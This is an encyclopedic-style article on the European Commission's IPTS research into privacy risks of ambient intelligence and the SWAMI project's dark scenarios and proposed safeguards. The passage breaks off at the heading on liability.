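# The IPTS studies of privacy and risk in ambient intelligence, and the SWAMI project

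## Ambient intelligence and the first studies of its risks, 1999 to 2005

Ambient intelligence is a vision of computing in which chips and sensors are built into everyday surroundings such as furniture, clothes, cars and roads. They exchange data over networks, recognise the people nearby and adapt to them, often without anyone noticing. In the years after 1999, the European Commission made this vision the centre of its computing research. Its foresight institute in Seville, the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS), developed the best-known stories of how people might live in such surroundings, and soon afterwards began to study what could go wrong. This research on risks led in 2005 to SWAMI, a study of the dangers by IPTS and four partners.

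*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) described ambient intelligence as the convergence of three technologies. The first is ubiquitous computing, a term the computer scientist Mark Weiser coined at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1988, which means putting small, cheap processors in everyday objects. The second is ubiquitous communication, which lets those processors exchange data with one another and with distant databases wherever a person goes. The third is an interface people can use by speaking or gesturing, without learning commands. Each is of limited use alone. A sensor in a doorway can register that someone has walked in, but the system needs a network to look up who she is and what she likes, and an interface to ask whether she wants the heating on.

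The Commission adopted the vision largely for industrial reasons. In 1999 the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), the experts who advised the Commission on computing research, called for Europe to start creating an "ambient intelligence landscape". In *Ambient Intelligence*, a talk for IPTS, Punie and Burgelman (2004) said the aim was to keep European industry competitive up to about 2010. The vision also fitted well with the goal EU leaders set in Lisbon in 2000, which was to become the world's most competitive knowledge economy within a decade. Ducatel and colleagues judged that no company or continent yet led the field, and that Europe was strong in mobile communications, portable devices and embedded computing. Computing then received €3.6 billion of the roughly €16 billion in the Sixth Framework Programme, the EU's research budget for 2002 to 2006. Punie (2003) noted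 in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life* that Microsoft alone spent about as much on research every year.

IPTS was one of seven institutes in the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service. It analysed where technologies were heading and what that might mean for Europe, but did not make policy. Its clients were the Commission's departments and the other EU institutions, including Parliament.

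### The scenarios for 2010

ISTAG commissioned the scenarios in May 2000. IPTS developed them with the Commission's Directorate-General for the Information Society and 35 experts from across Europe. Martin Schuurmans, a senior executive at Philips, chaired the working group that oversaw the process. The immediate purpose was to focus the debate on what the Sixth Framework Programme should fund. The experts wrote short stories of daily life in 2010, which they offered as plausible futures rather than forecasts. They then worked backwards from each story to the technologies, markets and social changes it would require.

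There are four stories. Maria, a business traveller, walks through immigration without stopping because the device on her wrist handles the identity check. Carmen shares a car to work and orders her groceries on the screen of her fridge. Annette and Solomon study in a room whose software plans their day and discusses their assignments with them. Dimitrios, a 32-year-old employee of a food multinational, carries a "Digital Me", or D-Me, in his clothes or body, and his story depends most heavily on personal data.

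Dimitrios is having coffee with his boss and some colleagues at four in the afternoon. He does not want too many interruptions, so his D-Me answers his calls in a copy of his voice and accent. When his wife rings, the device compares her voice, her subject and her emotional state with what it has detected about his situation, and tries to put her off. Meanwhile it receives a request from the D-Me of an older man in a nearby metro station, who has left home without his medicine. Dimitrios has similar heart trouble and takes the same drugs. His D-Me sends back a list of the nearest pharmacies and of alternative drugs, but withholds his name. By now the software rates his wife's call as urgent and rings him. Their nine-year-old son needs help with homework about Egypt. Ten minutes later the boy is talking by video, with live translation, to an Egyptian girl whom the D-Me has found.

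Almost all of this requires detailed data about Dimitrios. The D-Me has gathered data about him for two years, and in their technical notes Ducatel and colleagues wrote that such a device would register events, voices, locations, behaviours, preferences and emotions. The pharmacy episode requires his medical condition and prescription in a form that software can match against a stranger's request. His wife's call requires a model of her voice and moods. The device also has to analyse the voices around him to work out that he is busy, and nobody in the story asks the boss or the colleagues whether they mind. Dimitrios set up the D-Me once and meant to update it, but never did.

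In the less cheerful notes beside the story, his wife hates the device and suspects him of leading parallel lives, and a server crash at his provider has destroyed part of the record. Ducatel and colleagues also acknowledged that the D-Me would make money only if people shared personal information freely and companies could profit from brokering it.

The experts also discussed the dangers in their own stories. They concluded that people would accept ambient intelligence only if it inspired trust and ordinary people could control it, with an "off-switch" within reach. Otherwise these technologies could easily take on an aspect of "them controlling us". They also observed that more open systems tend to reduce privacy, and that technology was outpacing regulation. Maria sometimes switches her device off, but an off-switch is of little use to a traveller who cannot check in to a hotel without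 the device. The notes on her story include a prediction that choice would narrow for "AmI dissidents", because companies would find it costly to serve people both with and without the new systems.

Their main remedy was more research. They wanted "precautionary" studies of privacy, control and social cohesion, and security technologies that would support rights to anonymity and privacy through some combination of biometrics, digital signatures and genetic methods. The proposal to use biometrics and genetic methods shows how unsettled the thinking still was, since they protect a person's account by collecting data about their body.

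### Doubts about the perfect world

IPTS took up the risks quickly. In September 2001, seven months after the scenarios, its monthly journal ran a special issue, *Aspects of Cyber-Security*, with an article on the future of identity by Laurent Beslay and Marc Bogdanowicz, one of the compilers of the scenarios. A September 2003 report by Yves Punie, a social scientist at IPTS, went further by examining the vision of ambient intelligence itself. He wrote it for EMTEL, a Commission-funded network of research centres that studied media and technology in everyday life.

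The report centres on what Punie called the privacy dilemma. Surroundings that serve people before they ask must keep a record of what those people have done and what they prefer, so the convenience requires some loss of privacy. Shops and phone companies already kept such records in 2003. Sensors would add what people do offline and at home, and networks would allow searches across databases that used to be separate. Punie did not expect individuals to protect their privacy by themselves. Drawing on work by Priscilla Regan, he noted that people keep the default setting unless the alternative is easy, obvious and cheap, and that the default online is to collect personal data.

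He also doubted that hiding the computer would make people comfortable with it. A telephone becomes mentally invisible when its owners are so used to it that they stop noticing it, whereas a concealed sensor is physically invisible from the start. People cannot easily control something they cannot find, so concealment might harm acceptance. Learning software adds to the difficulty because it becomes less predictable as it learns, and it is unclear who is responsible for its mistakes.

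When such software chooses for a whole household, it will also sometimes have to put one member's preferences ahead of another's. In a test house that Philips launched in 2002, a son complained that the program in charge of the family's entertainment favoured his father's preferences, though this is only an anecdote.

Punie's sharpest criticism was of his own institute's scenarios. He wrote that they show successful people in a perfect world: an assertive businesswoman, a relaxed and well-connected employee, an active housewife and a community of keen learners. The poor and the less educated hardly appear, and hardly anything breaks down. This criticism is slightly overstated, since Dimitrios's story briefly includes a server crash and a marital quarrel, but neither changes the plot. Punie thought worst-case scenarios would give a better understanding of the future, and cited one in which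 a spelling error destroys a person's life. SWAMI took up that approach two years later.

### The report to Parliament

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many governments, especially the US government, expanded their surveillance. The European Parliament's Committee on Citizens' Freedoms and Rights, Justice and Home Affairs asked the JRC to report on how new technologies would affect security and privacy. IPTS responded in 2003 with *Security and Privacy for the Citizen in the Post-September 11 Digital Age*, which Punie co-wrote. IPTS (2003) summarised the findings that December in its monthly journal, discussing three technologies in turn.

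Identity management covers the systems people use to prove who they are online, as well as biometrics and RFID tags, which are small chips that send an identifying number to a radio reader. These systems can protect people against fraud, but errors multiply as the number of users grows, and stronger security takes more of everyone's time. The report's greater concern was that future tags, implants and DNA "sniffers" could identify people without their noticing. Opting out was hardly an answer, because people without a digital identity would lose access to the services in exchange for their privacy. *Digital technologies post-September 11th*, the Commission's announcement of the report on CORDIS, gave the plainer example of a product-tracking tag that can also identify the product's owner.

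Location-based services use the position of a mobile phone to offer its owner something nearby. They can also help an ambulance find a patient, but most uses would be commercial, and a growing number of companies would hold the data. The particular danger was that someone could combine a person's movements with other records and infer far more about her behaviour than the location data alone revealed. An EU directive due to apply from the end of October 2003 required network operators to obtain consent before they reused or passed on a phone's location, except for emergency calls. IPTS still saw open questions about who owned the data, what consent meant in law, and whether companies were allowed to send people unsolicited offers.

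IPTS developed the idea of the virtual residence, which Beslay and Punie set out in 2002. It covers the connected home of the future and its residents' lives online and on the move. Ambient intelligence risks blurring the line between private and public. Online, few signs mark a space as private the way a closed door does, and in 2003 the law did not define where a person's private space began. IPTS therefore proposed giving the virtual residence legal protection like that of a physical home. Daskala and Maghiros (2007), in *D1gital Territ0ries*, explained that this protection should cover household data even on servers that other parties control, and that residents would take turns managing the data they share. The comparison with a home is limited because a house stands in one place and has a known owner, while data about a family can exist in many copies and may concern guests as well.

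IPTS argued from these three cases that the balance between security and privacy, which Europe had settled over years of democratic process, was shifting and needed some correction in favour of privacy. Terrorism was only part of the cause. Companies that collected personal data for profit also contributed, and the shift had begun before 2001. Surveillance systems can also come to be used for purposes they were not designed for. IPTS therefore held that intrusive measures against terrorism should be limited in time and scope and based on the actual threat rather than the perceived one. Measures for the information society at large needed a longer-term balance. IPTS did not expect the market to provide it, because privacy-enhancing technologies were expensive and few customers asked for them, and thought this failure could justify regulation. It also wanted someone to "watch the watcher",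 and stronger rights against employers, companies and fellow citizens, from whom people had less protection than from the state.

The article considered what technologies make possible and gave no figures on actual abuse. It began by warning that the new technologies would stretch the ability of existing legislation to protect personal data, but later suggested that the legal framework was "adequate and future-proof" because procedures for reviewing it were in place. Both statements can be true only if somebody carries out the reviews.

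In 2005 IPTS wrote a further study for the same committee, on recognising people by their faces, fingerprints, irises and DNA. *Biometrics at the Frontiers* expected a "diffusion effect", in which the technology would spread into commercial and everyday life once people were used to it in passports and at borders. It urged governments to define the purpose of each system clearly and to keep a fallback procedure for people the machines fail to recognise.

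### Promoter and critic

IPTS was by now both promoting and questioning ambient intelligence, often through the same people. Bogdanowicz supervised Punie's report and Jean-Claude Burgelman led the project, and both had helped to compile the scenarios that Punie criticised. To their credit, the criticism was published, though with a disclaimer that the views were the author's own. In its 2003 work plan, on CORDIS, the JRC gave its independence from national and commercial interests as one reason it was well placed to study privacy and identity. Its independence from the Commission was less clear, since under the same plan it was supporting the Directorate-General for the Information Society, its partner in the scenarios.

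The two roles conflicted less than one might expect, mainly because IPTS treated privacy in both as a condition of success. Ducatel and colleagues wanted trust because people might otherwise reject the technology. Punie looked for bottlenecks to "bend the trend towards" ambient intelligence. Even in the article on the report to Parliament, the stated reason for defining a virtual residence in law was to help people accept the new environment. This was a sensible way to address a Commission that was paying for the research, and it probably made the Commission more willing to listen than outright opposition would have. But the argument has a gap. If people put up with an intrusive system out of habit or for lack of an alternative, the need for acceptance gives nobody a reason to change it, and what Punie wrote about default settings suggests that people often would put up with it.

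The talk that Punie and Burgelman gave in Munich in November 2004 shows both roles. They presented ambient intelligence as "the European way" to a user-friendly information society and as an accepted paradigm for research, and a few slides later listed control, privacy and security among the lessons from everyday life. On the closing slide, under the words "Time to act", they called for concrete applications and large-scale testing, and listed privacy as something to discuss.

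## The four dark scenarios, 2005

SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) was a research project that took up Punie's call for worst-case stories. It ran from February 2005 to July 2006, and the Commission funded it through the Sixth Framework Programme, which also supported the technology. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Karlsruhe coordinated the project. The other four partners were VTT, Finland's technical research centre; the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whose researchers handled the law; the London consultancy Trilateral Research; and IPTS. IPTS led the work on the scenario report, which Punie and his colleagues Sabine Delaitre and Ioannis Maghiros edited with David Wright of Trilateral.

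According to the project's entry on CORDIS, the stories were meant to expose risks from technologies that would mostly be invisible to the public. The partners would then study research and policy options that could serve as safeguards. The entry also lists "user acceptance" among the aims, which was already a concern in IPTS's earlier studies.

### What the optimists had assumed

The partners began by reviewing more than 70 research projects and roadmaps, most of them EU-funded, in *Privacy, Identity and Security in Ambient Intelligence* (Friedewald, Vildjiounaite and colleagues, 2005). Some contained full stories with characters and a plot, like the ISTAG scenarios. Others gave a short example to demonstrate a prototype. The largest group only described a situation in which the technology might help, such as finding skiers under an avalanche.

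To compare uneven visions of ambient intelligence, the SWAMI researchers broke each one down in the same way: who the main actor was, where the action took place, what the person was doing, what information flowed, how much control the system had, and which technology it relied on. The actor and the place matter because expectations of privacy vary with both. A disabled person may give up some privacy in return for support, and most people accept restrictions in public that they would not accept at home.

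The reviewers distinguished three levels of control. A system has low control when it only carries out commands, medium control when it gives advice, such as telling a driver to slow down before a bend, and high control when it acts on a person's behalf, for example by rejecting a phone call. In every vision of the more distant future, the system had high control over security and privacy, and none showed people deciding who could see their data. The reviewers also asked whose interests a system with high control would serve, since a shop that owns the sensors has little reason to let customers overrule the system.

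The typical user in the reviewed scenarios was a healthy, well-off adult who did things alone. A television chose programmes by measuring one viewer's physiological signals, without considering anyone else who might be watching. Cheerful music woke a sleeper, on the assumption that the whole family wanted to get up at the same time. Parents opened video links to check on their children, and it was unclear whether the children could refuse. Nearly everyone had accepted the technology and could afford it, and in the health scenarios it worked excellently. Punie had made a similar criticism of his own institute's four stories, and the review showed that the problem was common across the field.

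Tracing where the information would go led the reviewers to more specific warnings. Identity data would be stored in a personal device, a central database or both, and would be sent between them at each check. In one project, an emergency call containing the injured person's identity passed through other cars and a petrol station on its way to the rescuers. The reviewers concluded that the home and the personal device would probably hold the most data about a person's identity, health and finances, which makes the loss or theft of a device serious. Almost all the visions assumed benefits, but only a minority explicitly mentioned threats. One overlooked threat was that an "intelligent bed" designed to weigh an elderly person to detect illness can also register how many people are sleeping in it.

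### How the partners wrote the stories

*Dark scenarios* (2010), a chapter in the project's book, describes the method. After the review, the partners held a workshop with outside experts to identify the most important threats and vulnerabilities. At a second, internal workshop, they brainstormed until they agreed on rough outlines for four contrasting stories, which they then wrote up as scripts.

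The SWAMI partners tested the scripts in two ways. In the "technology check" they asked whether the devices in a story were probable. The flexible screen on a character's sleeve, for example, was based on a prototype that Philips showed in September 2005. In the "reality check" they looked for press reports of similar events. For a scene in which the police wrongly suspect a man because of a computer profile, they cited a *Wired News* report about a nun and an American terrorist watch list. All the partners then reviewed all the scripts, cutting doubtful points and sharpening the rest. They analysed the texts only once they were stable, and took both the stories and the analyses to another workshop with outside experts.

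The four scenarios differ along two axes, one running from individual to societal concerns and the other from private to public ones. The family in the first scenario is closest to the individual and private ends, while the morning television programme in the last is about society and public life. The fit is loose, since the family also goes to work and to the park.

### The borrowed blouse

The first story follows the Sebastianis, a middle-class family with a smart home, through one bad day. Paul works from home for a security company, in a study with a fingerprint lock. He leaves for a meeting, and a folded carpet stops the door from closing behind him. His teenage son Ricardo gets in with some friends, fools the iris scanner with a print-out of his father's iris, and spends 200 euros from his father's account. Meanwhile, blackmailers have blocked the house's systems, and Paul receives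 an intruder alarm with no live picture. The system used to alert the police automatically, but this feature was turned off because of too many false alarms. As Paul is about to leave for home, his boss tells him that the police have asked for all the company's data on him. She cannot propose him for promotion until the matter is cleared up.

His wife Maruja hurriedly buys their daughter a computer game because the offer lasts only an hour, and the website contains spyware that collects personal data for sale. The partners use this episode to introduce "data laundering", which means passing illegally collected data through enough transactions that it looks legal and companies can use it to target customers. They suggest that a buyer who does not check where the data came from could be treated like a receiver of stolen goods. Later, during a presentation to a client, Maruja accidentally displays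 on the big screen an advertisement for a sex-related product, which her shopping software had found after she asked for a "really funny" present for a friend. The automatic minutes record only sound, so when her boss reads them the next day, he or she sees no reason for Maruja's poor performance and concludes that she was badly prepared. She will probably lose her annual bonus.

At lunchtime Maruja walks to the park in a blouse with a built-in screen, which she has borrowed from her friend Claire. A gang reads the RFID tag in the blouse and learns which shop sold it. They hack the shop's customer database and find that the buyer is a well-off woman who lives alone in the richer part of the city. Assuming that the woman in the park is the buyer, they expect her flat to be empty. But Claire is working at home. The burglars punch her in the face, take her wallet, some jewellery and her wrist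 communicator, and wreck the computer that holds the communicator's backup. Claire had kept her profile offline to protect her privacy, so she now has to train a new device from scratch.

The database was correct, but the gang wrongly assumed that the person carrying an object was its owner. The same mistake could occur in a lawful system that uses tags to recognise customers.

The partners analysed each story in seven steps, and the blouse shows how this worked:

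1. **Framing.** They set out who is involved, where and when. Here it is a family whose home, work and public lives increasingly overlap.
2. **Technologies.** They listed the devices, including clothing tags that a stranger can read from a distance and trace back to a shop.
3. **Applications.** They asked what people do with those devices. Alongside advertising and navigation, they listed a new criminal use, which is finding out whether someone is at home.
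4. **Drivers.** They looked for the motives behind these uses. Companies want to personalise their services, customers want convenience, and thieves want to find wealthy people who are out.
5. **Issues.** They identified human error, loss of control, disproportionate suspicion, identity theft within the family, and exclusion.
6. **Law.** They argued that the tag's number becomes personal data once someone can link it to a purchase record, so data protection law forbids reading it in secret. The gang also committed illegal access under the Cybercrime Convention, and one could argue that a tag so easy to read is a defective product.
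7. **Conclusions.** They called for better security and additional legal measures, and for consumers to be more careful about special offers and the settings on their devices.

The steps make the analysts consider motives and law as well as the gadget, but the analysts can still overlook things. The burglary is the most violent event in the story, yet the partners did not discuss it under any of their five issues and returned to it only in the legal step. Their advice to consumers would not have helped Claire, who had only lent a friend a blouse.

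### A bus crash, a data theft and a morning programme

In the second story, a bus takes 46 elderly tourists from Germany and Austria through Florence. A child has hacked the city's traffic system, the lights at a major junction turn green in all directions, and the driver swerves into a lamppost. The partners had a precedent, since the United States had outlawed certain transmitters in 2005 after hackers used them to change traffic lights. Some passengers wear health monitors that do not work with the Italian system, so the rescue centre counts only 32 people on board and sends too few ambulances. Paramedics give priority to people with more serious injuries and to those with private insurance. Monika Klein, 84, has an outdated monitor because her insurer would not pay for an update, so the paramedics have neither her medical record nor her current readings. She says she is only exhausted,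 and they leave her on a bench. She has internal bleeding and dies on the way to the hospital. Another passenger almost gets an injection meant for someone else because he has picked up the wrong monitor. At the hospital, the staff want the complete medical record of a man with a few scratches. He had restricted access to it after a scandal over the illegal sale of health data, and he has to sign a waiver of the hospital's liability before anyone will treat him.

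The third story is set in 2017 in the boardroom of the Data Mining Corporation, which buys data about people from hundreds of sources and sells profiles back to many of them. Its clients include insurers, shops, police forces and intelligence agencies. Three employees in London have copied about 16 million records and flown to Costa Rica. Each was authorised to see part of the database, and together they could reach nearly all of it. The company requires its staff to carry location implants and can check the sensors in their homes and cars, but the thieves have probably had the implants removed, and Costa Rica has no network that could track them. At $100 a record, a price the partners took from a *New York Times* report on stolen credit cards, the data would be worth $1.6 billion. The head of media relations wants to keep the theft from the police and the victims because the company is planning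 to list its shares in Tokyo. The company says nothing for a few weeks, until fraud and blackmail increase sharply and the *Financial Times* traces the data back to it. The US government then rescues the company on grounds of national security. Two years later, consumer groups have taken it to court in London, and its president has left for Costa Rica with a $100 million severance package. The story draws heavily on Robert O'Harrow's *No Place to Hide*, a book about American data brokers. Its main assumption is that business ethics will have changed little by 2017.

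The fourth story is a morning television programme. A member of the European Parliament explains why he has joined a campaign against personal profiling. He missed a jazz concert on holiday because the company with exclusive rights to his family's profile had merged with another, and he had not signed up for its new travel service. When he began switching off his sensors in public, an airport lounge refused to admit him, even though he showed his card. He says refusing to be profiled does not help much, because companies have a profile for "the anonymous" too. A hotel turned away a friend of his because of a preliminary check that had covered only five per cent of the data. An environmental scientist complains that Antarctica has thousands of climate sensors while the Sahara has almost none, and a reporter describes how a virus threw the city's traffic lights into chaos. The last report is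 about a rock concert with almost 50,000 people. Someone hears a loud bang, and the system sends calming messages, but only to people whose devices are running the "concert" profile. Others start to leave, the system begins evacuating part of the arena, and in the confusion the organisers clear all of it, although nothing had happened. The security patrol's first priority was to arrest, as a precaution, everyone using the name on a ticket they had bought from a tout.

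Malicious people do little of the damage in these scenarios. A hacker starts the crash in Florence, but incompatible equipment and an insurer's decision lead to Mrs Klein's death. At the concert, the sensors correctly find no danger, and the trouble comes from people who receive no message or do not trust the one they get. This makes the scenarios a more useful warning than another story about hackers, because better protection against intruders would not prevent this kind of harm.

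### Plausible stories without probabilities

The American sociologist Gary Marx (2008) wrote in *SWAMI, How I Love Ya*, his foreword to the partners' book, that every analyst of new technologies should be able to use this method. Forewords tend to be favourable, but his reasons are good. He valued the two checks because they make the stories more plausible than fiction, and he pointed out that the stories "extrapolate rather than predict".

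He also wrote that some observers might object that it is too strict to require that similar events have already happened. By that standard, nobody could have used the Exxon oil spill as a scenario beforehand, because nothing like it had ever occurred and it depended on a series of highly improbable events.

The *Exxon Valdez* is a poor example. Tankers had already caused larger spills off Cornwall in 1967 and Brittany in 1978 when it ran aground in Alaska in 1989, so a search of old newspapers would have turned up precedents. But the general point is right, because some failures may appear only when very large numbers of devices interact, and no newspaper can have reported those yet. Researchers studying future technology ought to be especially interested in them.

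The partners made the check to ensure that the stories were not "too far-fetched". This seems sensible, since they were writing for policy-makers and planners, who could easily have dismissed a horror story about technology that hardly existed. In practice the check was looser than the objection suggests. For the blouse, they cited a technical article on RFID security and a news report about a teenager who hacked Paris Hilton's phone, neither of which describes a burglary. The partners looked for evidence that individual steps could happen and then joined the steps together themselves, so the method allows for an unprecedented disaster, though it has more trouble with one in which a single step is unprecedented.

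A chain of events can be very unlikely even if each step is plausible. The burglary requires a gang with a reader in the park, a tag they can trace, a database they can break into, a borrowed blouse and an owner who happens to be at home. If these five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, they would all occur together about three times in a hundred. The real odds on any given lunch break must be far lower. But if millions of people wore such clothes every day, even a very rare event would sometimes happen, though the story gives no way to tell how often.

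The partners' seventh step includes asking "how likely is it?", but none of the four conclusions gives a probability. Without one, readers cannot tell from the stories which danger deserves the most money, or whether the harm outweighs the benefit. The partners noted that automatic alarms can reduce deaths on the road, but one death in Florence is no basis for estimating how many people the same system would save.

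The stories can show how a harm comes about, and therefore where someone could prevent it. The gang finds Claire only because the tag still works after she has bought the blouse and the shop keeps a record linking it to her. Disabling the tag at the till would prevent this, and if that costs very little, a shop can decide it is worth doing without knowing the exact risk. A second emergency system for people without working health monitors would cost far more, and a government deciding whether to pay for one would need the estimates that the scenarios leave out.

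## Safeguards and recommendations, 2006 to 2009

After writing the scenarios, the SWAMI partners looked for ways to prevent the harms depicted in them. They held their final conference in Brussels in March 2006 and published their results as a book in 2008. Most of their proposals are in *Safeguards* (2010), a long chapter in the paperback edition. The legal proposals take up the most space, because the partners doubted that European law was adequate for ambient intelligence.

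### Where the law fell short

The main privacy law at the time was the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. It generally allowed companies and public bodies to use personal data if they specified a purpose, collected only what that purpose required, informed the person and, in many cases, obtained consent. A mail-order company with a printed form can meet these conditions much more easily than the operator of a street full of sensors.

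Ambient systems collect data before anyone knows all the uses for it. A record of when people open doors might later help predict who is ill or looking for another job. The partners wanted each new purpose to meet all the legal requirements afresh.

Consent is a problem because the systems exchange data constantly, and people cannot approve every exchange. Even if they could, a company that controls a service they need could impose its terms. The directive also gave people a right to know who was using their data and why, but the partners feared that with so many systems, honouring it would become an "administrative nightmare".

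The directive covered only information about an identified or identifiable person. In an ambient intelligence environment, that could include almost everything people do, even sleeping and breathing. But a system can follow someone without knowing her name. If the same coat passes a tag reader every morning, the system can use the coat's tag number to build a profile of the wearer and treat her according to that profile. Lawyers disagreed about whether the directive applied to such profiles. The partners thought it could, but no court had decided the question. If any doubt remained, the partners wanted legislators to change the law.

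The partners also saw the "reasonable expectation of privacy" turning into an expectation of being monitored. If legal protection depends on what people can reasonably expect, every new camera weakens it. They argued that people would still need privacy, perhaps in new forms such as a right to be left offline at certain times or in certain places.

Other gaps were more specific. The law protected a home against physical entry, but police could read a family's letters on a distant server without entering the home. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a court could convict a man on evidence the police had obtained in breach of his right to privacy. Consumers who bought at a distance had seven working days to withdraw, but generally lost this right once a service had begun with their agreement or if the goods were personalised. Ambient services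 would usually be instant and personalised. Wright, Gutwirth and Friedewald (2007), in *Shining light on the dark side of ambient intelligence*, concluded that legislators had to amend the existing rules.

### Collecting less and revealing less

The technical proposals start from four properties that the partners took from an international security standard:

- **Anonymity:** people can use a service without disclosing who they are.
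- **Pseudonymity:** they can do so and still be accountable, for example because a trusted third party knows the name behind the pseudonym.
- **Unlinkability:** they can use several services without anyone discovering that the same person used them all.
- **Unobservability:** nobody else can tell that they are using a service at all.

All four are harder to achieve among hidden sensors than on the internet or a phone network, where people can at least use a public computer or switch off the phone. A personal device also contains its owner's data, and a video recording shows people's faces whatever name they use.

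The partners therefore wanted systems to collect less data. A motion sensor, for instance, could log the frequency and strength of a movement and discard the full signal. They also wanted systems to record times and places approximately, or relative to some other event, because exact ones make it easy to match the records of different systems. A service that recommends nearby restaurants could broadcast its whole list to every phone in range, so that no phone has to send a request revealing where it is. This takes more bandwidth, which the partners accepted for the sake of greater safety.

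The partners considered video cameras and sensors that measure the body the greatest threats to privacy. A recording can reveal details that nobody noticed at the time, and a pulse or skin reading can reveal illness and feelings. *Safeguards* recommends limiting both to safety uses until software can recognise sensitive material and avoid recording it. Such software would also have to apply common sense and the etiquette of different cultures, and the partners admitted that this was a long way off. The restriction could therefore have lasted a long time, but it has a loophole, since a shop or an employer can describe almost any camera as a safety measure.

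Usage rules could stay attached to data after a system has collected it. A machine-readable licence attached to a person's health record might permit a hospital to use it for treatment and forbid its sale. Auditors could later check whether the hospital had complied, even after it had deleted the record. These rules work only if every computer that receives the data follows them. The partners wanted tamper-resistant methods, but these still needed research.

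Some proposals would give people more control over these systems. If a shopping program wrongly infers that someone wants beer every week, she should be able to restore its earlier state instead of waiting for it to correct itself. People should also be able to disconnect without anyone knowing why, so that going offline does not look like an attempt to hide. This would have helped the politician at the airport lounge in the fourth scenario, but it would work only if faults and flat batteries remained common enough to be a plausible explanation.

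### The dispute over biometrics

Stephan Engberg and Andreas Pfitzmann, two experts who spoke at the Brussels conference, objected to basing security on biometrics. Systems that recognise faces or fingerprints always rely on an approximate match, and someone can fool the sensor with a copy, as the son does with his father's iris in the first scenario. People also leave their fingerprints and show their faces everywhere, so using biometrics is rather like publishing a password. Someone whose fingerprint is stolen cannot replace it.

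The partners accepted part of this. They wanted sensors that check whether a finger or eye is alive. If a fingerprint was stolen, they wanted the systems that had used it to switch quickly to another method. They opposed biometrics as a universal identifier, partly because it was not accurate enough and partly because it would make separate databases easy to merge. A card kept by its owner could hold the data needed to check her identity, without a central database.

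For everyday use they favoured combining several weaker measurements, such as weight, height and the way a person walks. These are less useful to a thief than a fingerprint, and a device can check them repeatedly without bothering its owner. But a system that can recognise people by their walk can also do so without their knowledge, one of the dangers IPTS had warned Parliament about in 2003.

### Breaking the chain in the blouse burglary

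In the blouse burglary, the thieves have to read the tag, match it to a shop's records and find the buyer's address there. A tag that responds only to authorised readers would stop them at the first step. Anyone with a reader could get the number from most tags at the time, and the partners advised designers to avoid cheap tags without access control.

Wiping the product details from the tag at the till would help hide where the blouse came from. But if the tag keeps its number, thieves who guess the shop can still find the purchase in its database. For tags that must keep working, for instance to help owners find lost clothes, the partners wanted a new number after the sale. Thieves could then read the tag but not match it to Claire. Even if they broke into the database, they would gain little from a shop that kept its purchase records under pseudonyms, or encrypted them and stored the parts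 separately.

None of this corrects the thieves' mistake about who owns the blouse, but breaking any earlier link is enough. If the tag's number changes only once, anyone with a reader could still recognise the same blouse from one day to the next. To prevent that, the number would have to change each time the tag communicates, an approach the partners recommended for personal devices and objects.

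Their proposal for recovering from a theft would have helped Claire less. They recommended that a replacement device load its owner's settings from a backup, "like a home server", but the burglars had wrecked Claire's home server.

### Standards, trust marks and publicity

The partners did not expect technology to be enough, so they added a long list of social measures. They recommended that companies state how far they comply with ISO 17799, an international standard for managing information security, although its drafters did not have ambient intelligence in mind. They also recommended that designers build networks that auditors can inspect. Audit logs are mainly useful for finding out what went wrong once a breach has happened, but they can also deter intruders and help to prosecute them.

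Trust marks are labels for companies that have passed an independent check of how they handle data. About eight years after the first appeared on the web, few people knew of them, and the industry promoting them had an interest in lenient standards. The partners concluded that voluntary schemes needed to be backed by enforceable law. They were similarly cautious about customer ratings, which help only where people can choose between suppliers, because people cannot choose the sensors in their street.

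The partners wanted education to begin with schoolchildren and include the training of computer scientists. They also wanted networked devices to carry privacy warnings, much like those on tobacco. Public bodies could use their buying power to create demand for safer products, and researchers on publicly funded projects should examine the risks of their work and involve users early. The partners thought bad publicity was perhaps one of the best safeguards. It works best against well-known companies and much less well against data brokers the public has never heard of.

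### Transparency by default, with some prohibitions

The first legal recommendation was that law and technical design should be used together. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had argued that "code", the design of software and networks, regulates behaviour much as law does. Software can make a forbidden act impossible, whereas a law usually punishes people after they break it. Legislators could therefore require designs that protect privacy. FIDIS, a research consortium on identity, called a similar approach "Ambient Law", and argued that building legal rights into the technology would let citizens exercise them in practice.

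The partners then divided legal rules into two kinds. Transparency tools, which include most data protection law, permit the use of personal data but make that use visible and hold whoever uses the data accountable. Opacity tools protect part of a person's life by forbidding intrusion into it. The partners made transparency the default, summing it up as "Yes, you can process, but …", and reserved prohibitions for particular cases.

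They applied the default to profiling as well. People and animals have always formed expectations from past experience, so the partners saw no reason to ban computers from doing it. But the directive already restricted decisions based solely on an automated profile, and the partners supported this as an opacity rule. They also suggested:

- places at work without surveillance, such as bathrooms and rooms for short breaks
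- a ban on using evidence obtained by violating privacy
- a ban on irreversible implants except for medical purposes
- limits on using the most powerful biometrics for everyday activities

*Safeguards* calls its examples a "wish list" and acknowledges that they do not necessarily form a coherent whole. The partners defended their case-by-case approach as the way lawyers work, which is reasonable. But they gave no general test for when transparency is too weak, so a legislator facing a new device would have to start the argument again.

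The partners had themselves identified a further problem with transparency, which is that people cannot read hundreds of notices a day. They proposed short notices with links to fuller ones, and software agents that would read the terms and give or refuse consent for their owners. The law would first have to recognise consent given by a program. An agent would save its owner a lot of reading but could not improve her bargaining position. For example, if the only hotel in town required a full profile, she would have to provide one or go without a room.

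Some European researchers hoped to strengthen that position by making personal data the property of the person it describes. The partners doubted this would work, because property can be sold and people who need a service would often sell their data cheaply. Ownership also would not protect people from hidden sensors or from public bodies that can demand data, and it would not cover the conclusions a company draws from the data.

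The partners also did not want a single European lawmaker for ambient intelligence. Member states controlled important matters such as identity cards. Data protection authorities, children's commissioners and standards bodies were already acting as "little legislators". The partners valued this diversity, though it could mean that a company faced several sets of rules and that citizens did not know whom to ask.

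The partners recommended that manufacturers carry out a privacy impact assessment before introducing a new technology. This is a study of the technology's risks to privacy, done together with the people it would affect. The partners suggested that the law could make the assessment compulsory for each use of RFID. They did not explain who would judge the result, or whether a bad result should keep a product off the market.

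### Who pays when something goes wrong

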